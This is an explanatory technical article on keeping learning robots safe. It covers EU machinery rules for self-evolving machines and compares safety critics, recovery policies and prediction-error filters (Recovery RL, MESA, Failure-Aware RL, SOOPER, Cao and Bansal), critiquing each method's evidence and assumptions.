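European law addresses machines that change after sale. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction to the original date of 14 January. Legislators can still amend it, so manufacturers should work from the latest consolidated text. It has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
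- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and these data must remain available for a year.

For all machines within the regulation's scope, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a hazardous way, even while the machine is learning. An independent body must also assess any system that continues to evolve and uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

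These rules favour a clear division between the policy that learns and the fixed safeguards around it. An assessor can certify a torque limit, a trigger set or a recovery controller that updates cannot alter, but not how a walking policy will behave after a month of updates. A recovery policy that keeps learning is subject to the stricter procedure. AutoSafe falls between these cases because its boundary and safe controller are fixed, but a learned number, p, determines how early the safe controller takes over. An assessor could rely on the behaviour at the boundary but would have to assume the least cautious value of p everywhere else.

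The division works better for an arm than for a humanoid, because an arm's fixed layer only has to stop it. A humanoid's recovery controller has to succeed from every state in which the policy might trigger it, and a changed policy may trigger it when the robot is moving faster or is in the middle of a different gait. The assessor would therefore have to test the controller across the whole boundary of the trigger set, not just on the states the original policy visits.

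Nguyen and colleagues found in their survey that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical skill, and that current safeguards largely overlook changes in the robot's body. Freezing the safety software does not solve the second problem, because a recovery controller that passed its tests with new motors may fail when those motors are hot or the robot's gears have worn.

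## Predicting which actions are dangerous

The A1's recovery policy takes over when the body tilts by more than 15 degrees, a rule engineers wrote by hand. Writing such a rule is much harder for an arm that must pull a milk carton out of a crowded fridge using camera images. A safety critic is a network that instead learns from data to estimate how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure from a given state. A filter can use this estimate to reject the action before the robot carries it out.

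### Learning from recorded failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic on recorded steps. Each record has a label c_t, which is 1 if the robot has broken a constraint at step t and 0 otherwise. Training moves the estimate Q_risk(s_t, a_t) towards

c_t + (1 − c_t) γ_risk Q_risk(s_(t+1), a_(t+1)).

This is the ordinary critic's update with failures in place of rewards. An episode ends at its first failure, so the factor (1 − c_t) removes everything after it. If γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot will eventually fail. A smaller γ_risk gives less weight to distant failures.

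If the task policy proposes an action whose Q_risk estimate is above a threshold ε, the filter replaces it with an action from a recovery policy. The recovery policy is trained to choose actions with a low Q_risk.

Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and ε is 0.3 (invented values). If failure is certain in k steps, the risk is 0.8^k, which exceeds 0.3 only when the failure is five or fewer steps away. At fifty steps a second, the filter therefore reacts a tenth of a second before the failure. If the failure is only 50 per cent likely, the risk is half as large and the filter reacts two steps ahead. A lower threshold would give more warning, but the recovery policy would also interrupt more safe actions.

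The critic learns from the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so an action can get a low risk score because the recovery policy usually returns the robot to safety afterwards. As in Yang and colleagues' method, the program trains the task policy on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced that action. Without this relabelling, a simulated arm rarely completed its task.

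The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. In three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method tested. The score was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

which can hide damage. A run with 29 successes and 9 violations scores 3, and so does a run with 2 successes and no violations.

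Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. They suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor when the recovery policy takes over, which is practical only if the robot moves slowly enough for the supervisor to respond.

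### Where the examples of failure come from

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) points out that this approach is circular. A robot needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what to avoid, but each example it produces is a failure that the critic should have prevented.

In a simulated task where an arm had to remove one block without toppling others, Recovery RL performed much worse if its critic and recovery policy had not first learned from recorded data. Stopping their updates during the task reduced performance less. The standard data set had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

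The examples of failure used to train a predictor of dangerous actions have to come from simulation, old records or real failures. A simulator can produce any number of falls, but its physics don't fully match the real robot's. Old records require no new data collection, but they may come from a different robot, or from the same robot before its gears wore down. Real failures have the right physics, and people can stage them to limit the harm. In their surgical arm experiment, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the robot in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. Touching a plastic block slowly provides collision data with little risk of damage, but there is no comparably safe way to make a full-sized humanoid fall. Staged failures also include only the kinds people anticipated.

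### Failure-Aware RL

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li and colleagues used staged failures to protect a robot arm while it improved an already trained policy by trial and error. They aimed to reduce failures that usually require human intervention.

Their safety critic is a world model with an additional output C, which predicts whether a step is a failure. Before the arm acts, the model imagines the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures:

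risk = Σ γ_risk^k C(z_(t+k), a_(t+k)), for k from 0 to H.

Here z is the model's compressed description of the state. A recovery policy takes over if the risk exceeds a threshold. This model predicts only the near future, step by step, whereas Recovery RL's critic compresses the whole remaining episode into one number. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns. Li and colleagues say they had too little failure data to keep updating the recovery policy. Because the world model is fixed, its predictions do not improve when the arm discovers a danger during training.

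FailureBench consists of four tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm. For each task, the researchers collected 120 examples of recovery and between 20,000 and 200,000 steps of data containing failures. They produced these failures by adding noise to the trained policy, so that it would fail in the ways it was likely to during exploration. The arm then trained for a million steps. On average, it had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes than the same learner without protection.

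The table gives the number of failed episodes for the full method and for two versions in which Li and colleagues replaced one part.

| Simulated task | Full method | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner instead of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck, staying within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball, staying within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
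| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the ball, which keeps rolling after the arm has kicked it. In the vase task, the results varied too much between runs to show which version did better. Even the full method failed often, with one failed episode for every 295 steps in the wall task, which would be about one a minute at the real arm's five steps a second.

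Li and colleagues also report that their method outperformed three standard algorithms for constrained decision processes by more than 800 per cent on average. This comparison is of return only, so it does not show which method caused less damage.

The 73 per cent reduction in failures on the real Franka arm is measured in failed time steps, so one collision could count several times if it lasted several steps. The count also leaves out the failures that people staged beforehand by steering the arm remotely for 10 to 20 minutes per task.

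The paper's other headline figure, an 11.3 per cent rise in performance, matches the protected learner's average gain over its own starting returns. It is not an advantage over the unprotected learner, which gained 15.0 per cent by the same calculation, though from lower starting returns. The protected learner finished with a higher return on two of the three tasks, but the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. The safest conclusion is that the protection did not noticeably slow learning.

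Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions can improve learning if safe actions receive more reward on average than risky ones. This assumption is reasonable for an arm that can receive no more reward after breaking the object, but not for a quadruped whose riskiest gait is also its fastest.

### Meta-learning the danger estimate

A fixed safety critic can become wrong when the robot changes. For example, a quadruped can fall from a smaller lean when it has a box on its back, although a fall still means its body hitting the floor. Luo and colleagues built MESA for this situation, in which the failures stay the same but the actions that cause them change.

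MESA applies MAML to the critic. The outer loop searches for starting weights that, after a few learning steps on recorded failures, give accurate danger estimates for many versions of the robot. After the robot changes, MESA adapts the critic to a small set of new data, trains a recovery policy on the same data, and then uses both as Recovery RL does.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA only in simulation, on five tasks. In one, the running robot HalfCheetah had lost power in a joint and had to learn to run without hitting its head on the floor. The critic first learned from four data sets, each with about 400,000 steps and 14,000 violations. It then received 40,000 steps of random movement by the newly damaged robot, including 2,400 violations. During the learning that followed, MESA reduced violations by up to half across the tasks compared with earlier methods.

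That comparison leaves out the 2,400 violations in the adaptation data. A quarter of the data was enough, while an eighth gave worse protection. Even a quarter meant ten episodes of random movement and, at the same rate, about 600 violations, which few owners would accept on a damaged robot. The two simplest tasks, in which a point moves around obstacles, needed only 100 and 200 steps of new data, with 15 and 36 violations respectively.

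In those simple tasks, a critic trained on the pooled data did almost as well as meta-learning, probably because the safe routes changed little between versions. Meta-learning had a larger advantage on HalfCheetah and on a four-legged "ant". The advantage also held when HalfCheetah's joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their power, although the training data covered only complete joint failures.

Luo and colleagues expect the adapted critic to be too cautious at first, which would be better than not being cautious enough. They attribute this to training data that consist largely of violations. But violations make up only about 3.5 per cent of the HalfCheetah training data and 28 per cent of the ant data, so the explanation is doubtful, at least for HalfCheetah.

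### Constraints in the outer loop

MESA meta-learns only the danger estimate. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) instead builds the constraints into how it meta-learns the policy. Averaging the updates for several tasks can violate some tasks' constraints, so the method projects the update onto the region where all the tasks' constraints hold.

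Khattar and colleagues show that their bounds on average violations improve as the tasks become more similar. The improvement is therefore smallest after an unusual change, when a robot may most need protection.

Little of this work has been tested on real hardware. Ni and Kamgarpour ran only simulations, and so did Li and colleagues, whose method tracks the robot's belief about its task.

Safe learning has a longer record on real machines in a simpler problem, the tuning of a few controller settings. Wendl and colleagues credit safe Bayesian optimisation with real-world success, but note that it can handle only a few parameters. The method fits a statistical model to the settings measured so far, and tries a new setting x only if

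μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ limit.

Here μ is the predicted value of something that must stay low, such as vibration, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and β sets how cautious the search is. The search starts from a setting known to be safe and expands as measurements reduce the uncertainty. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) reports a test of this approach on a real precision motion system.

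How far the search spreads depends on the prior, the model's initial assumption about how quickly vibration can change between settings. If the prior is too smooth, σ is too small and the search may try a damaging setting. If it is too rough, the search hardly leaves its starting point. Meta-learning could estimate the prior from data on earlier machines of the same type instead of relying on a guess, but the estimate would still be unsafe for a machine that is more sensitive than its predecessors. The precision-motion test shows that cautious tuning can work on hardware, but not that a meta-learned prior would make tuning safer.

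### A cautious policy and a budget

The cautious policy that Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, falls back on is called the prior policy. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of carrying on with the current pair of policies. SOOPER estimates the cost of taking one new action and then following the prior policy. The new policy may act only if

c_past + γ^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d,

where c_past is the discounted cost so far in the episode, Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and d is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

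SOOPER makes its predictions pessimistic by adding λσ to the predicted cost at each imagined step, where σ is the learned dynamics model's uncertainty and λ sets its weight. In an invented example without discounting, the budget is 1, the robot has used 0.4, and the model predicts a further cost of 0.3. In familiar states, uncertainty might add 0.1, bringing the total to 0.8, and the new policy may act. In unfamiliar states, it might add 0.5, bringing the total to 1.2, which is over the budget, so the prior policy would act.

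The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an imagined episode ends whenever the rule would switch to the prior policy. The new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return that the prior policy would have earned. Training therefore favors avoiding the switch only where the new policy can earn more within the budget. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the new policy to gather data there. As the uncertainty shrinks, the rule permits more actions.

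Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof needs five assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a bell curve with a constant spread.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly with the state and action, at rates no higher than known limits.
- The dynamics belong to a family of functions whose complexity has a known bound.
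- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated range of uncertainty.

The smoothness assumption fits hard contact poorly, because the forces on a leg change abruptly when the foot strikes the ground. The working version of SOOPER also measures uncertainty by the disagreement within a group of neural networks, whose range of predictions may not include the true dynamics. The theorem gives a reason to expect the design to be safe, but an engineer could not use it to certify a particular robot.

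In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller ran at 60 Hz and had to handle delays in the actuators and the motion-capture measurements. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Averaged over five random seeds, the reward roughly doubled, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

This is some of the best hardware evidence for safety during learning, because the researchers measured cost after every iteration instead of only at the end. However, the budget limits average cost, so individual runs could have exceeded it, and five runs are too few to rule out frequent violations. The car also returned to a starting position after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with constraints that hold for particular states with high probability.

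### When the danger estimate is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the danger estimate has the same sim-to-real gap as the policy. If a simulator gives wet tiles too much grip, the policy learns strides that are too long and the safety critic rates them as safe. The policy and the safety critic are then wrong about the same actions, so the critic gives little protection where the robot needs it. Further learning can make this worse because it favours actions whose risk the safety critic underestimates, just as it favours actions whose return the ordinary critic overestimates.

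*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch and went 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. One existing filter measured uncertainty by disagreement among several predictors. The predictors were all wrong in much the same way, so their disagreement stayed low until the car hit an obstacle. SOOPER could have the same weakness, since it also relies on disagreement. A second filter checked whether its danger estimates were consistent with each other, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model.

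Cao and Bansal instead compare the model's predictions with what the sensors then show. The prediction error is

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖,

where ẑ_t is the predicted state and z_t the state inferred from the latest observation, both in the world model's compressed form. From past errors, the filter calculates a radius q. It then searches all the states within q of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value V it finds. V is the smallest safety margin the robot would reach even if it acted as safely as possible from then on, so a value below zero means that the model expects failure whatever the robot does. If the lowest V is at or below a threshold, a safe policy takes over.

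The radius is a quantile of the past errors, chosen so that about a fraction α of new errors fall outside it. After each step, the filter adjusts the working value of α:

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 if it did not. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, while a hit raises it by 0.01. A separate limit, q_max, keeps the search from considering states that make no physical sense. On the slippery patch, the error rose at once, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

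In a harder simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal made the world model less accurate, their filter had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures but often stalled the arm mid-task.

A real Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 under each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

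| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and the disagreement filter rescued many, the other two very few |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued the most, and the next best rescued half as many |

The arm runs at 15 steps a second, so a ten-step delay lasts two thirds of a second. These results support the use of prediction errors, but a tomato on the floor is a mild failure, and the arm was replaying recorded commands with no policy learning. A policy that adapts could respond to the filter's interventions or find new actions whose danger the filter underestimates.

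Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, the limit for a run of T steps is

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T,

and it holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, the error could therefore exceed the radius on 56 per cent of steps without violating the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the run resembles the calibration data, which may no longer be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

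The search also makes each step slower, at about 40 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card compared with about 18 for the other filters. An arm that receives 15 commands a second has 67 milliseconds for each, but a quadruped that receives 50 has only 20, so its filter would need a faster search.

### When the first error does the damage

As with APRL, the prediction error appears only after the action that caused it, so the filter's extra caution begins with the next action. The filter therefore cannot prevent damage from the first mispredicted step, such as a broken leg. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive for this reason.

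They partly allow for this by starting the radius at q_max, so the filter is most conservative while it has little data. This protects the robot at the beginning of a run, but not if the floor changes after ten minutes of small errors. By then the radius has shrunk to fit those errors, and one large error barely moves the quantile. If α_t is 0.2, it takes five misses in a row to bring it to zero and the radius back to q_max. At 15 steps a second, this takes a third of a second, during which an A1's lean grows about eightfold in the pendulum model.

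A designer could set a minimum radius so that the filter never relaxes completely, but the filter would then intervene unnecessarily more often. SOOPER's uncertainty penalty acts before the first error, but only if the model's uncertainty is high in the dangerous state. On the slippery patch, the predictors' disagreement was no higher than elsewhere.

A robot can instead test its predictions with small actions, so that its first error does little damage. A quadruped can press lightly on a new surface and compare the slip with its prediction before it shifts its weight. An arm can approach an unfamiliar object slowly enough that a misjudged contact does no harm. This works when a small action reveals the same error as a large one. A cracked leg may hold under a light load, with no prediction error to warn of the crack, and then break under a heavy one. The amount of damage then depends on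 speed and force limits that do not rely on predictions.
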